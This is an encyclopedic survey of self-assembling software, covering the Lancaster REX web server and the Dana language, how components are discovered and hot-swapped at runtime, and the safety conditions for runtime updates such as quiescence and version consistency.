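# Self-assembling software and the safety of programs that change their own structure

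## What self-assembling software is and where the idea came from

Self-assembling software, also known as emergent software, builds itself out of small parts while it runs, and keeps revising its choice of parts as conditions change. The standard example is a web server, a program that sends pages and pictures to browsers that request them, from Lancaster University in England. Programmers at Lancaster wrote the parts but did not specify how to combine them. *REX* (Porter, Grieves and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced their platform of the same name, reports that the system "begins with no knowledge that it is specifically assembling a web server". It finds the parts, works out which of them fit together, and starts a working server. It then exchanges parts while still answering requests, until it settles on the combination that answers fastest.

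Several of the parts do the same job in different ways. One starts a new thread, an independent line of execution, for every client, while another hands clients to an existing group of threads. Some versions keep recently requested files in a cache, a store in fast memory, and some compress files before sending them. No combination is best for all traffic. In the group's tests, servers with a cache and no compression answered faster than servers with both when clients repeatedly requested the same small text file, but slower when they requested image files. When the requests ranged over many different files, these two combinations were the slowest of the four compared.

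The claim about "no knowledge" applies only to the program that chooses how to combine the parts. Programmers built their knowledge of serving web pages into the parts themselves, and the starting part, which opens a network connection and passes each client on, ensures that the result will be a web server. The choosing program works with a list of labels, one for each possible combination, and the numbers it receives after selecting one.

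### Terms and definition

A component is a small unit of code that offers one or more interfaces and may need other components to work. An interface is a named list of functions with their input and output types. A cache interface, for example, might list one function to store an item and another to fetch it. Any component that implements both can serve as the cache, whatever rule it uses to discard old items when memory runs short. The pool is the set of components that a system may build itself from at a given moment. An assembly (called a "configuration" in the REX papers) is a complete, connected selection of components that forms a running program. The 2016 pool allowed 42 assemblies of the web server. The controller is the program that chooses which assembly to use. It switches between assemblies through hot swaps, each of which replaces a component while the program that uses it keeps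 running.

The formal definition also dates from 2016, in Porter and Rodrigues Filho's *Losing Control*. It starts from a goal G and a set SU of small software units. Each unit has one or more variants that do the same thing by different techniques. At least one unit emits metrics, which are numbers that measure how well the software is doing, such as response time. At least one emits events, which are reports about the software's inputs or surroundings, such as the type and size of a request. Let A be the set of working assemblies that can be built from SU, e the present conditions, and S(a, e) the degree to which assembly a satisfies G under e. The system searches for the a in A with the largest S(a, e), and searches again when e or SU changes. S serves as the objective function, the quantity built from metrics that the controller tries to maximise. At the start the controller has no values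 for S, and it can get them only by running assemblies on live traffic.

Porter and Rodrigues Filho leave open how people should state G. In their prototype, it consists of the starting component and a set of unit tests, short programs that check whether the result does what it should. The longer journal version, *Defining Emergent Software using Continuous Self-Assembly, Perception and Learning* (Rodrigues Filho and Porter, 2016), assumes that automated tests have approved each assembly before the live system may use it. The REX paper more simply assumes that all possible assemblies are valid. The optimisation therefore compares programs already assumed to be correct, and a fault that appears later has to show up in the performance measurements the controller receives. For example, Porter and Rodrigues Filho suggest that if a sorting component relies on a graphics processor and that processor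 fails, the component should report extremely slow sorting, so that the controller learns to prefer a version that runs on the ordinary processor.

In emergent software, the design is what emerges. The overall behaviour is supposed to match the goal, and any surprise should lie in which parts turn out to work well together. In organic computing and multi-agent systems, by contrast, many similar programs interact and a pattern appears at the level of the group. Emergent software has produced surprising designs. Barry Porter told GCN (2016), a news outlet for government technology staff, that the system had built the web server in a way "we would never have imagined would be the best solution", and that his team then had to do some meticulous verification.

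### Where the idea came from

The oldest idea behind self-assembling software is component-based software, the practice of building programs from units that interact only through declared interfaces. Earlier component models such as OSGi, OpenCom and Fractal treated a running program as a graph, with components as nodes and connections as edges, and let a supervising layer change the connections. Porter and colleagues kept the graph but found that these models made many ordinary programming practices difficult, such as creating several objects from one component and passing them around. They therefore designed a new language, Dana, in which every element of a program is a replaceable component.

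The motive came from industry, where IBM warned in October 2001 that computing systems were becoming too complex for people to install, tune and maintain. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003) set out IBM's plan for systems that manage themselves according to goals that administrators give them, much as the autonomic nervous system regulates the heartbeat without conscious attention. Such systems would configure, optimise, heal and protect themselves. In one example, an accounting system installs five new modules, finds faulty output in three of them within minutes, returns to its old version, and uses log files and the dependencies between modules to identify which one caused the fault.

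The basic unit of autonomic computing is a managed element, such as a database or a server, paired with an autonomic manager that runs a loop. The manager monitors the element and its surroundings, analyses the readings, plans a change and executes it. All four steps draw on a shared body of knowledge, and researchers call the loop MAPE-K, after the initials. For example, a cloud service completes the loop once when it reads its processor load, finds it too high, plans to add two machines and starts them. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still uses MAPE-K to sort the ways language models might help with each step.

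Academic work on software architecture supplied the knowledge in the middle of the loop. *Self-Adaptation in Industry* (Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea of self-adaptation to a 1998 paper by Oreizy and colleagues. A self-adaptive system now usually means any software that monitors itself and changes its settings or structure in response. Some years after the 1998 paper, David Garlan's group, known for the Rainbow framework, argued that such a system needs an explicit model of its own architecture to reason about changes to the whole. In 2007 Jeff Kramer and Jeff Magee separated managing adaptations from managing the goals behind them.

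In all this work people wrote the models and the policies. A model lists the states a system may be in and the ways to get from one to another, and a policy sets out which change to make under which conditions. Porter and Rodrigues Filho object that writing either one takes a detailed understanding of the system, and IBM had proposed autonomic computing because systems were getting harder to understand. Emergent software does without both. It keeps the loop, with one module that collects metrics and events, another that assembles the software, and a learning module between them, but its knowledge comes from trials on the running system. Porter and Rodrigues Filho acknowledge that with this approach "we lose the ability to understand exactly how a given system works".

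People still have a larger role than the phrase "losing control" suggests. They write the components, decide what to measure, and choose the objective function. In the REX experiments, they also hand-wrote the classifier that sorts traffic into kinds so that the system can recall what worked before. Kephart and Chess expected self-management to reduce human error overall but to "greatly magnify the consequences of any error humans do make in specifying goals". That old warning is more pressing for emergent software. A reviewer can at least read a written policy, but a badly chosen metric in emergent software takes effect through a long series of choices that nobody wrote.

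### Tuning and the four degrees of structural change

Tuning changes a value that existing code reads, such as the size of a cache or the number of threads. It has a much larger research literature than runtime assembly, and large databases may have hundreds of such settings to tune. Some writers treat tuning and structural change together. *MORPH* (Braberman, D'Ippolito and colleagues, 2015), a reference design for adaptive systems, counts components, the connections between them and operational parameters as parts of a system's configuration. The distinction is worth keeping for safety, because a structural change may produce a combination of code that nobody has run before, while tuning keeps the code that engineers tested, although perhaps at a setting they never tried. The border is a little blurred, since a switch that turns compression on also changes which lines of code run. Such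 a switch counts as tuning here because the code for both settings was in the program from the start.

Structural change comes in four degrees.

1. Choosing among fixed parts. People close the pool before the program starts, and the controller picks assemblies from it. Engineers could in principle list every assembly beforehand. The web server experiments of 2016 were of this kind.
2. Admitting new parts. People add components to the pool while the program runs, as the definition of emergent software expects them to. A list of assemblies made at launch soon goes out of date.
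3. Writing new parts. The system generates the code of components itself, so that the pool comes to hold code no person wrote and perhaps none has read.
4. Changing the controller. The change reaches the program that does the choosing, and with it the way all later changes come about. People wrote the controller of the Lancaster web server, and it does not rewrite itself. Self-modifying agents, AI systems that edit the code or instructions that determine how they will work in future, do reach this degree.

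The degrees need not occur in this order. An AI agent can revise its own instructions while its tools stay the same, and a system with a fixed controller can keep writing new components.

### How far the approach is used

Emergent software remains a research technology. Lancaster University (2016) announced REX as a possible way to reduce the high energy use of data centres, reasoning that servers better suited to their tasks would do less processing and use less power. The 2016 experiments ran on machines in a production data centre, but the researchers sent the requests from their own client machines, and some of these requests were replayed from a log of traffic to a NASA web server.

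The range of applications has widened since then. *Self-Designing Software* (Porter, Faulkner Rainford and Rodrigues-Filho, 2025), an article in *Communications of the ACM*, reviews about seven years of work. Besides web servers, the group has applied the method to caching systems, scheduling work across many machines, microservices (large applications split into small networked services) and interactive media streaming. In the streaming work, the controller also determines which parts of a picture to render on the viewer's device and which on a remote computer. These are research projects, the streaming one in partnership with a media organisation, and the field around them is small. *Emergent Web Server* (Rodrigues Filho, Alberts and colleagues) offers the server to other researchers as a shared test case, and notes that learning for systems whose components can come and go has had less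 attention than online learning in general.

One obstacle to wider use is that the method needs several components for the same job to choose from, and most programs have only one. The Lancaster group's answer is to keep components small so that variants take little effort to write, but the group also reports that it is hard to predict which variants will be useful in a given deployment.

Self-adaptation in the wider sense is common in industry, mostly in a simpler form. Weyns and colleagues invited 355 practitioners to a survey between late 2020 and mid-2022 and received 184 valid responses, 100 of them from people who had worked with a concrete self-adaptive system. The researchers found respondents through their own professional networks, so the figures are a poor guide to how common such systems are, but a better one to what they do. Of the descriptions respondents gave of systems they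 knew, 33 concerned auto-scaling, which adds or removes copies of the same program or machine as demand changes, and 28 concerned auto-tuning. Eleven concerned automated reconfiguration, and the examples quoted are build systems that compile and test a new version whenever a programmer changes the code. None of the survey's categories corresponds to a program that discovers its parts and learns how to combine them.

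Learning was also a minority method for deciding when to adapt, mentioned in 12 answers, compared with 16 that described checking a reading against a threshold. As for human involvement, 19 of the 100 called most of their organisation's adaptive systems fully automated, 31 called them semi-automated and 47 reported a mixture. One of the remaining three described theirs as "fully-automated till first incident".

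## How a system finds its parts and assembles itself

Before the controller of a self-assembling system can try different assemblies, another part of the system has to identify which ones exist. In REX, the Lancaster platform, the assembly module does this. It starts from a single component, called the main component, and has no diagram of the finished program or list of parts.

### Discovery step by step

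Porter and colleagues illustrate the structure of a program with a small tool that copies a file. Its main component provides an interface called App, which contains the function that starts the program, and requires an interface called File, which lists functions to open, read, write and close a file. The main component does not specify which code will do the reading and writing. To find candidates, the assembly module goes through these steps:

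1. It reads the list of interfaces that the main component requires.
2. It turns the name of each interface into a directory path. For an interface named io.File, it looks in the directory "io".
3. It scans that directory and collects every component that provides the interface.
4. It reads what each of these components requires in turn, and repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has followed up every requirement.
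5. It lists every complete combination, and gives each one a string of text as its label. According to Porter and Rodrigues Filho, the string contains a compressed list of the components in the assembly and the connections between them.

Step 2 works because every Dana project has the same layout. One directory tree holds the source code of the interfaces, and a second tree of the same shape holds the components that implement them. Many other component models require programmers to write a separate file that describes how the parts connect. Porter and colleagues wanted programmers to write only the components themselves, so they let the position of a file do that work. The price is that a component in the wrong directory stays invisible, however well it would fit. It also follows that anyone who can write to the right directory can add a candidate to the pool, since the assembly module can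 repeat the scan periodically to pick up new components. (Parts fetched from public registries raise the same issue on a larger scale.)

The controller receives the list of strings and sends one back to request the assembly it describes. If no program is running yet, the assembly module loads the components into memory, connects each required interface to a component that provides it, and calls the main function. An engineer who keeps a log of the requested strings can later tell which combination of components was running at a given time.

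If a program is already running, the assembly module compares the current assembly with the requested one. It starts at the main component, follows the connections outwards and notes each point where the two assemblies use different components. Porter and Rodrigues Filho call the result a "minimal differential graph". At each point of difference, the module loads the new component and everything it needs, swaps it in while the program runs, and then removes the old component and any parts that only the old component was using.

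For example, the web server might be using a thread pool, compression and a cache that discards the least recently used item. If the controller requests the same assembly with a cache that discards the least frequently used item, the two assemblies differ in one component, and the module swaps it. If the controller instead requests a server with neither cache nor compression, the difference is one level higher, in the component that reads each request and forms the reply. The module replaces that component and removes the cache and the compressor, because no other part needs them. The thread pool stays in place in both cases.

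### Why the web server has 42 assemblies

The web server consists of more than 30 components, but most, such as those that handle text or network connections, come in only one version. The part of the structure that can vary draws on 15 components. The main component requires a request handler, which divides clients among threads, and the pool has two of these. Each request handler requires an HTTP handler, which reads the request and forms the response, and there are four: a plain one, one that compresses, one that caches, and one that does both. The pool also has two compressors and six caches.

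Multiplying all these numbers would give 2 × 4 × 2 × 6 = 96, which is too many, because the plain HTTP handler has no use for a cache or a compressor. The correct count follows the requirements of each handler:

- The plain handler gives 1 possibility.
- The compressing handler gives 2, one for each compressor.
- The caching handler gives 6, one for each cache.
- The handler that does both gives 2 × 6 = 12.

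These add up to 21, and each can go with either request handler, so the total is 2 × 21 = 42.

A seventh cache raises the total to 2 × (1 + 2 + 7 + 14) = 48. One new file adds six programs because the new cache can work alone or with either compressor, under either request handler. A third compressor would add 14 to the original 42, since it could work alone or with any of the six caches, again under either handler. The number of programs a new component adds depends on how many other components it can combine with, and large systems soon have more possible programs than anyone can test.

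### The same interface with different behaviour

The discovery procedure checks that one component provides functions with the names and types another requires, but not that two components with the same interface behave alike. Porter and colleagues treat all variants of an interface as equally valid and expect them to differ only in performance. That expectation is reasonable when one small team writes the whole pool, but it depends on the programmers' discipline because the procedure does not enforce it.

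The file-copying tool shows how this could fail. It uses a function in the File interface to open its output file for writing. Two components could provide this interface with identical function names, inputs and outputs but treat an existing file differently when opening it for writing. One empties the file, while the other adds new data after the old contents. Both designs are sensible. If yesterday's copy is still on the disk, the first component produces a correct copy and the second produces yesterday's data followed by today's. Discovery would list both assemblies, and neither would report an error.

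The unit tests that Porter and Rodrigues Filho attach to the main component would help only if someone had thought of this case. Both versions would pass a test that always copies to a new file.

A mismatch can also mislead the controller. The only metric in the web server experiments is response time. Suppose a careless programmer adds a cache that identifies files by name and ignores their folders. Two pages called "index.html" in different folders would then share one cache entry, and some visitors would get the wrong page. Response times would fall, because the server would find a stored page more often and read from the disk less. The controller could settle on this assembly because of the fault. REX has no defence against this in the discovery stage, because it assumes that every assembly it finds is valid.

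### Types that describe a conversation

One way to narrow the gap is to put more information into the types. In *Multiparty Session Types for Safe Runtime Adaptation in an Actor Language*, Harvey, Fowler and colleagues (2021) propose this for programs whose parts run at the same time and exchange messages. They point out that the interfaces in REX describe function calls and their results, but not the protocols that concurrent components follow. If two components exchange numbers and text, an ordinary interface does not show which comes first, or whether one component will wait for a message that the other never sends.

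Programs in the language EnsembleS consist of actors. Each actor has private memory and a single thread, and interacts with other actors only through messages. A multiparty session type specifies who sends what type of message to whom, and in what order, in a conversation among several actors. The programmer can describe the whole conversation once, and a tool derives each actor's part. The compiler then checks that each actor's code follows its part before the program runs.

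The paper's online shop shows how this works with discovery. A customer logs in and asks for item prices until they leave or send an address. The shop needs a courier only if the customer sends an address, so the courier joins the conversation late, and the shop can choose one by parcel weight or customer location. The shop's code searches for an actor with exactly this session type: accept a connection from the shop along with a delivery address, send back a reference number, and disconnect. A courier that expected payment before giving a reference number would have a different session type, so the search would not return it. An ordinary match on names and types might have accepted it and left the two actors waiting for each other.

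Replacement follows a similar rule. In another example, a program looks for old actors that sort data with bubblesort and replaces them with actors that use quicksort, which is usually much faster. The new actor must have the same interface and session type as the old one, and it takes over only when the old one returns to the start of its loop. The other participants can therefore keep exchanging messages as they were written to.

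Harvey and colleagues prove two results about a simplified version of the language. First, actors keep to their session types as the program runs, so no actor receives a message of a type it cannot handle. Second, the system does not reach a deadlock, in which actors wait for one another forever, as long as the protocols contain no dead ends and every search finds a match. A search without a match can leave an actor stuck, and the authors suggest a time limit that would turn the failure into an error the program can handle.

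These guarantees are stronger than those from matching names, but they cover the form of the conversation and not its content. A courier could return a reference number that belongs to another parcel. A replacement for the sorting actor could receive a list and send it back unsorted without breaking its session type. In the file example, a session type could forbid writing to a file after closing it, but it would not specify whether opening the file erases the old contents.

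The approach also has practical limits. Each actor can take part in only one session at a time. A candidate must have exactly the session type that the search specifies, so the search rejects actors that could safely do the job but can also do other things. Searches can specify properties such as battery level or version number, but the simplified language used in the proofs leaves these out. The work also assumes that there are no adversaries, whereas a pool that accepts parts from strangers might receive a component that declares one protocol and follows another.

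Harvey and colleagues also object that the adaptive parts of REX are designed ahead of time and that the system cannot be extended through discovery at run time. This seems too strong, because REX can repeat its scan and find components that did not exist at launch. However, a new component can only fill a place that an existing interface defines.

### Assembly across many machines

The assembly module in the 2016 experiments worked on a single program. In *Distributed Emergent Software*, Porter and Rodrigues Filho (2019) extended the approach to systems that run on many machines. Such a system still has to decide which components make up the software on each machine, but it also has to decide where each component should run and how many copies of it to run. In online services, engineers commonly make the last two decisions themselves or write rules for making them.

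The main result is that a single reward signal, which measures how well the whole system is doing, can serve as the basis for all three kinds of decision. The researchers implemented this in a data centre and in a pervasive computing environment, where small computers are spread through everyday surroundings. Their experiments used a baseline learning method, and they describe the machine learning needed for the full problem as an open set of challenges. The work is therefore better evidence that the machinery for distributed assembly can be built than that a controller can use it well. Using it well is difficult because the options multiply. Two copies of the web server that choose their assemblies independently already have 42 × 42 = 1,764 joint assemblies, before any decision about placement.

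Matching names and types is also weaker evidence that two components will work together when they run on different machines. When a program calls a function in the same process, it normally gets a result or an error. When the function runs on another machine, the request may get lost, or the reply may arrive after the program has stopped waiting. A component may therefore need to handle a remote cache differently from a local one, even if both offer the same list of functions.

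### Composition from a user's request

In all the Lancaster systems, people choose the program's purpose when they write the main component, and the controller looks for the assembly that best serves it. *Emergent Software Service Platform and its Application in a Smart Mobility Setting* (Knieke, Nyakam and colleagues, 2023) describes a platform on which the purpose can change with every request. When a user asks for something, the platform combines services that different providers already run into a new service.

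The prototype manages a car park. Separate services reserve a space, charge an electric vehicle, book a car wash, measure tyre pressure and give directions to a space. A user ticks boxes on a screen to choose, for example, a reservation, a tyre check and directions. The platform turns these choices into a formal goal, in this case that all three are done by the end. It then treats the request as a planning problem, a standard task in artificial intelligence in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Here the actions are the available services. Once the platform has a plan, an execution engine finds a running service for each step and calls the services in order.

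This design addresses meaning more directly than REX does. The platform keeps a shared vocabulary, called the domain, which people use to describe both what users want and what each service achieves. The planner can therefore select a service because its description includes "tyre pressure checked", whereas REX selects a component because its functions have the right names. But if a provider describes a service wrongly, a plan that uses it will look correct and fail in practice. Someone also has to maintain the vocabulary, and Knieke and colleagues themselves criticise earlier platforms for depending on a central body that sets standards.

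The evidence for the platform is thin so far. Knieke and colleagues report that the prototype composed and ran services that met explicit requests, but they give no success rates or timings, and they call the test case rather small. They also report that the platform cannot check during planning whether a service will be available when needed, and that it cannot undo steps it has already carried out. This weakness matters more as services start to act on the physical world. For example, a driver could end up with a paid reservation next to a charging point that is out of order. REX avoids part of this problem because its components are files on the same machine, and it loads a new component before it removes the old one.

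### Composition without a controller

A third design has no central program. In *Self-Organizing Software Models for the Internet of Things*, Arellanes (2021) proposes that components find and connect to each other by following rules built into them. The proposal is for the Internet of Things, the growing collection of everyday objects with network connections, which Arellanes put at over 17 billion. These objects move around, fail and lose contact, so the set of available components keeps changing.

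Arellanes gives an example in which several components connect themselves to meet three requirements. One requirement then disappears, and a component with better performance becomes available. The existing components rearrange their connections to include the new one and drop the one it replaces. No program outside the group compares the options or issues instructions.

The main argument for this design is scale. A central assembler needs up-to-date information about all the parts, and the number of states it has to handle grows explosively as parts come and go. Arellanes concludes that central control is unsuitable for open environments of this kind. The argument is plausible for billions of devices with many different owners, but much weaker for a web server or a data centre, where one organisation controls all the machines. The paper sets out a research programme and does not present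 a working system or measure the point at which a central assembler would fail.

The designs also differ in where a person could step in. REX produces a complete list of assemblies before it tries any of them, so an engineer could remove some entries or require a test for each. The car park platform produces a plan before it calls the first service, so a person or another program could inspect the plan first. A decentralised system has no such list or plan, and each component may have incomplete or outdated information about the others. Any check has to be built into the components' own rules or made while the system runs. Arellanes suggests giving the system explicit goals and verifying its behaviour during operation, but lists correctness as an unsolved problem, along with how such a system could explain its behaviour to users.

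In the example, one of the components adds a new connection point to itself to meet the changed requirements, which makes checking harder still. REX and EnsembleS both decide whether parts fit by comparing declared interfaces, so a component that can change its own interface while running would need a new check after each change.

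## How parts are replaced while the program runs

When the controller switches to a different assembly, REX has to replace components while the server is still answering requests. Some threads may be in the middle of a call to the old component, which may also hold data the program still needs, such as cached pages. Other parts of the program hold references to the component, which are the addresses they use to call its functions, and removing it carelessly would leave those references invalid. Engineers traditionally avoid these problems by shutting a program down before updating it, but they cannot do that when the controller tries a new assembly every ten seconds.

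### States that neither assembly could reach

Porter and Rodrigues Filho, in *A Programming Language for Sound Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021), describe a problem that remains even when calls, data and references all survive the exchange. Suppose engineers test assembly A, shut it down, and then test assembly B the same way. Each assembly can reach a certain set of states, depending on its inputs, and the tests give evidence about those states. A swap from A to B in the middle of a task can put the program into a hybrid state that belongs to neither set. No test of A or B alone could have covered that state, and a swap a moment later might produce a different hybrid state.

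Suppose a calendar program uses a component with two functions: a writer, which turns a date into text, and a reader, which turns the text back into a date. The component puts the day first in assembly A and the month first in assembly B. Both assemblies pass a test that writes a date and reads it back. While running as A, the program uses the writer to turn 25 April into "25/04" and keeps this text in a list. The controller then switches to B. When the program passes the text to B's reader, the reader reads 25 as the month and reports an error. This error would not occur in either assembly alone, because each assembly's reader and writer use the same order. Switching before the date was written or after it was read would have caused no error.

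With 3 April the result is worse. The old writer produces "03/04", and the new reader returns 4 March without any error.

Porter and Rodrigues Filho want a language to guarantee that after a swap to B the program is in a state that B could have reached by itself. They also consider a stricter rule, that the program must be in exactly the state it would have reached if B had been running from the start. They expect this to add much more overhead and perhaps to require a less general language. In the calendar, the leftover "25/04" breaks even the looser rule. The leftover "03/04" can satisfy that rule, because B could have written that text for 4 March, but the user still sees the wrong date.

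### The steps of a hot swap in Dana

A Dana program can create many objects from one component, each with its own data. For every object, Dana creates an implementation, which holds the data and runs the component's code, and a proxy, which passes calls to the implementation. The rest of the program holds references only to the proxy. Dana can therefore replace the implementation by changing one link inside the proxy, and every existing reference stays valid.

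Data that must survive a swap go into transfer fields. The interface declares these fields so that all its variants agree on their form, but only the object itself can read or change them. A hash map, for example, stores values under names, and each variant may arrange them in memory differently. Before a swap, the old variant copies its contents into a plain list of names and values, and the replacement builds its own arrangement from that list. A button passes on only its position and label, so it needs no conversion.

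Porter and colleagues set out the swap as a fixed sequence. It changes the component behind one required interface of one other component, for example the cache behind the HTTP handler. Dana first deals with the interface:

1. It pauses the interface. Any thread that tries to create or destroy an object through it has to wait.
2. It lists all the objects that the program has created through the interface. The list is complete because the pause prevents new ones.
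3. It connects the interface to the new component.
4. It resumes the interface, and from then on every new object comes from the new component.

Dana then takes the objects on the list one at a time:

5. It pauses the object, so that new calls to it have to wait. If the program has destroyed the object since step 4, Dana skips it.
6. It creates a new implementation from the new component and gives it the old one's transfer fields.
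7. It points the proxy at the new implementation.
8. It resumes the object, and the waiting calls enter the new code.
9. It waits for any calls still running in the old implementation to finish.
10. It removes the old implementation but keeps the transfer fields.

This order is for objects with no state to carry over, which might include a compressor. A thread halfway through compressing a page finishes with the old code, while the next request uses the new code. Both versions can run at once because they share no data.

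If an object has transfer fields, step 9 moves to just before step 6. Suppose an object counts visitors, and a call in the old code has read 7 and is about to write 8. If the new code started at once, it could also read 7 and write 8, and one visitor would go uncounted. Dana therefore makes new calls wait until the old ones finish.

The change of order affects how long a pause can last. When an object has no state, a slow call delays only the removal of the old code, but when it has state, every new caller has to wait for the slowest call already in progress. If that call is waiting for a reply from another machine, the swap may block the object until the reply arrives.

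The 2021 description differs in that Dana keeps the interface paused until it has replaced every object on the list. Code that needs to create a new object may therefore wait longer than under the 2016 sequence, which was used for the published timings.

### How long the pauses last

Porter and colleagues measured 100 changes of assembly, five seconds apart, switching to each of the 42 web servers at least twice. They ran the test once on an idle server and once under a load that used the processor's full capacity. A microsecond (µs) is a millionth of a second.

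| What they timed | Idle, average | Busy, average | Busy, longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole change of assembly | 0.51 s | 1.35 s | 5.81 s |
| Pause in creating and destroying objects | 8.5 µs | 13.2 µs | 31.2 µs |
| Pause in calls to one object | 4.5 µs | 28.5 µs | 387.2 µs |

The first row is much larger because it covers work done while the server keeps answering. REX checks the request, compares the two assemblies and carries out each swap. It also waits for old calls to finish, which for objects without state happens outside the pause. This takes longer under load because more calls are in progress and REX shares the processor with the server. The other two rows cover only the time when some threads have to stop. In a busy server, many threads build up behind a paused object, and Dana has to release them one by one.

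The longest pause, 387 microseconds, was short but not negligible for the fastest requests. The best assemblies answered requests for a small text file in about 0.59 milliseconds, and the pause would add roughly two-thirds to that. Few requests would be delayed this way, because changing assemblies involved 1.22 swaps on average and never more than three.

The times in the table do not include loading components from disk, because all of them were already in memory. Porter and colleagues also give no separate results for objects with state, whose pauses include the wait for old calls to finish. A component with state and long calls could therefore pause for far longer than any time in the table.

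When a change needs several swaps, the server also passes through intermediate assemblies. If the new assembly has a different cache and a different compressor, REX replaces one and then the other, so the server briefly runs with one old part and one new part. This mixture is itself one of the web server's 42 assemblies. But if engineers had removed it from the list as unsafe, the server could still pass through it while changing from one approved assembly to another.

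### Waiting for a safe moment

Dana waits only for calls inside the object it is replacing to finish. Researchers in distributed systems have looked for stronger conditions, because a task may use the same component several times with gaps in between. *Efficient Dynamic Updates of Distributed Components Through Version Consistency* (Baresi, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a website made of four components. A portal asks an authentication component for a security token, a piece of data that proves who the user is. The portal sends the token to a processing component, which asks the authentication component to check it and then consults a database.

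Suppose engineers want to give the authentication component a stronger encryption method. Between issuing the token and checking it, the component has no calls in progress. If the engineers replace it at that point, the new version cannot recognise the token that the old version issued, and the user's request fails. A mismatch between old and new code on different servers also contributed to the Knight Capital trading failure of 2012.

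The oldest of the proposed conditions is quiescence. In *The evolving philosophers problem*, Kramer and Magee (1990) wanted general rules for changing a system's structure that would not depend on the data inside the application. Under quiescence, engineers may replace a component only when it is idle and every transaction begun by a component that depends on it has finished. A transaction is a complete task, such as one user's request with all the smaller requests it triggers. Until the replacement is over, the system must block new work in every component that might call the one being replaced, directly or through others. In the example, both the portal and the processing component have to stop. This is safe, but the system may block much work that would never have involved the component being replaced.

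*Tranquility* (Vandewoude, Ebraert and colleagues, 2007) argued that quiescence is too strict and interrupts applications more than necessary. Its weaker condition, tranquillity, allows a component to be replaced in the middle of a transaction if the transaction has finished with the component or has not used it yet. However, the paper counts only the requests that a component makes directly as part of a transaction, and assumes that any further requests made by the components it calls are independent. Once the portal has its token, it has finished with the authentication component, and the processing component has not called the authentication component yet. Tranquillity therefore allows the authentication component to be replaced then, even though this breaks the token.

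Ma, Baresi and colleagues (2011), in *Version-consistent dynamic reconfiguration of component-based distributed systems*, proposed version consistency to close this gap. Every transaction, including all the direct and indirect requests it triggers, must use only the old version of the component or only the new one. Applied to the token example, the conditions allow a replacement at these moments:

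| Moment in the user's request | Quiescence | Tranquillity | Version consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begun, but no token yet | no | yes | yes |
| Authentication component at work | no | no | no |
| Token issued but not yet checked | no | yes, and the check fails | no |
| Token checked, request still running | no | yes | yes |
| Request finished | yes | yes | yes |

To apply version consistency, the system records a "future" link from each transaction to every component it may still use and a "past" link to every component it has already used. A component can be replaced when it is idle and no transaction has both kinds of link to it. The system can wait for that moment, block some new requests to bring it about, or run both versions for a while and send each transaction to the right one.

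Baresi and colleagues compared these options with quiescence in a travel booking application, with added delays to imitate outside services. A normal booking took about 2.9 seconds. When requests arrived every 150 milliseconds on average, updating a currency converter delayed some bookings by up to 3 seconds under quiescence, but the delay was negligible under version consistency. A component that bookings used repeatedly was harder to update. Blocking new requests caused delays of up to 2 seconds, while running two versions kept them below half a second. Simply waiting failed because the component did not become free within 30 seconds.

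The shorter interruptions require more coordination between components. Quiescence needed 12 messages between components to update the second component, while version consistency with two versions needed about 746 at the heaviest load. In normal running, the extra software slowed responses by less than 2 per cent. Version consistency could also cause longer delays than quiescence. When it blocked requests under heavy load for a hotel component that shared a machine with two others, the delay per affected booking was 20 to 30 per cent longer.

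Waiting is the biggest problem in workflows, which are chains of tasks that may run for a long time. *Change Is the Only Constant* (Sokolowski, Weisenburger and Salvaneschi, 2022) proposes a way to shorten the wait. It calls an update non-essential if the update leaves the meaning of the component's behaviour unchanged, and it allows such updates whenever the component is idle. In simulations of 106 workflows, this reduced delays by 47.8 per cent on average compared with the existing safe methods. At least 60 per cent of the updates in the eight large code collections studied were non-essential.

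Two components can do the same job equally well and still be unsafe to exchange halfway through it. This can be a problem even for emergent software, which should be an ideal case because its variants are supposed to differ only in performance. Sokolowski and colleagues describe a travel workflow in which a new version of the hotel component uses a different format for booking numbers. Each version can book and cancel correctly on its own, but if an update comes between booking and cancelling, the new version may fail to find the booking or may cancel someone else's.

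Much of industry avoids the question by keeping all lasting data in a database rather than in the components. Engineers can then start the new version beside the old one and move traffic to it, all at once or in small steps. According to Sokolowski and colleagues, this does not work for every system, such as one whose components belong to different organisations and cannot share a database.

### Why no program can approve every update

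Gupta, Jalote and Barua call an update valid if the running program afterwards reaches a state that the new version could have reached from its own start. They proved in 1996 that validity is undecidable, so no tool can correctly determine for every proposed swap whether it is safe.

Baresi and colleagues give a short proof for their own definition of a correct update. Component A has a function f that calls a function g in component B twice, passing the first result into the second call:

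f() = g(g(2))

The specification requires f to return 0. In the old version of B, g returns 0 for every input, so f returns 0. The new version of g follows different rules:

- For input 2, it returns 1.
- For input 1, it returns 0.
- For any other input, it first runs some program h and then returns 0.

The new version is also correct on its own. The first call gives g(2) = 1, the second gives g(1) = 0, and h never runs. Now suppose the swap happens between the two calls, while B is idle. The old g has already returned 0, so the program calls the new g with input 0, and h runs. The function f returns 0 only if h eventually stops.

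A tool that could judge this swap for every h could therefore determine whether any given program will eventually stop. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it in general. The input 0 is like the leftover "25/04" in the calendar, because the old version produces it and the new version on its own would never have passed it on.

The proof rules out a method that accepts every safe swap and rejects every unsafe one, but it does not rule out checking a particular swap. Engineers therefore use methods that reject some safe swaps as well as the unsafe ones. Quiescence and version consistency do this by limiting when a swap may happen. Programmers can also mark fixed points in the code and allow updates only when every thread has stopped at one. This makes an update easier to reason about, but Hayden, Saur and colleagues, in *A Study of Dynamic Software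 Update Quiescence for Multithreaded Programs*, note the concern that it could delay an update indefinitely. Rommel, Dietrich and colleagues, in *From Global to Local Quiescence*, add that stopping all the threads at once harms quality of service and is very hard to get right. Dana's designers instead limited the programs that people can write.

### What Dana's rules exclude and what they leave

Porter and Rodrigues Filho claim that Dana can replace any component with another while guaranteeing that the whole system stays sound. The replacement protocol protects the object that Dana is replacing, much as a similar method did in the research operating system K42. The language must provide the rest of the guarantee by ensuring that a removed component leaves nothing behind that its replacement could not have produced.

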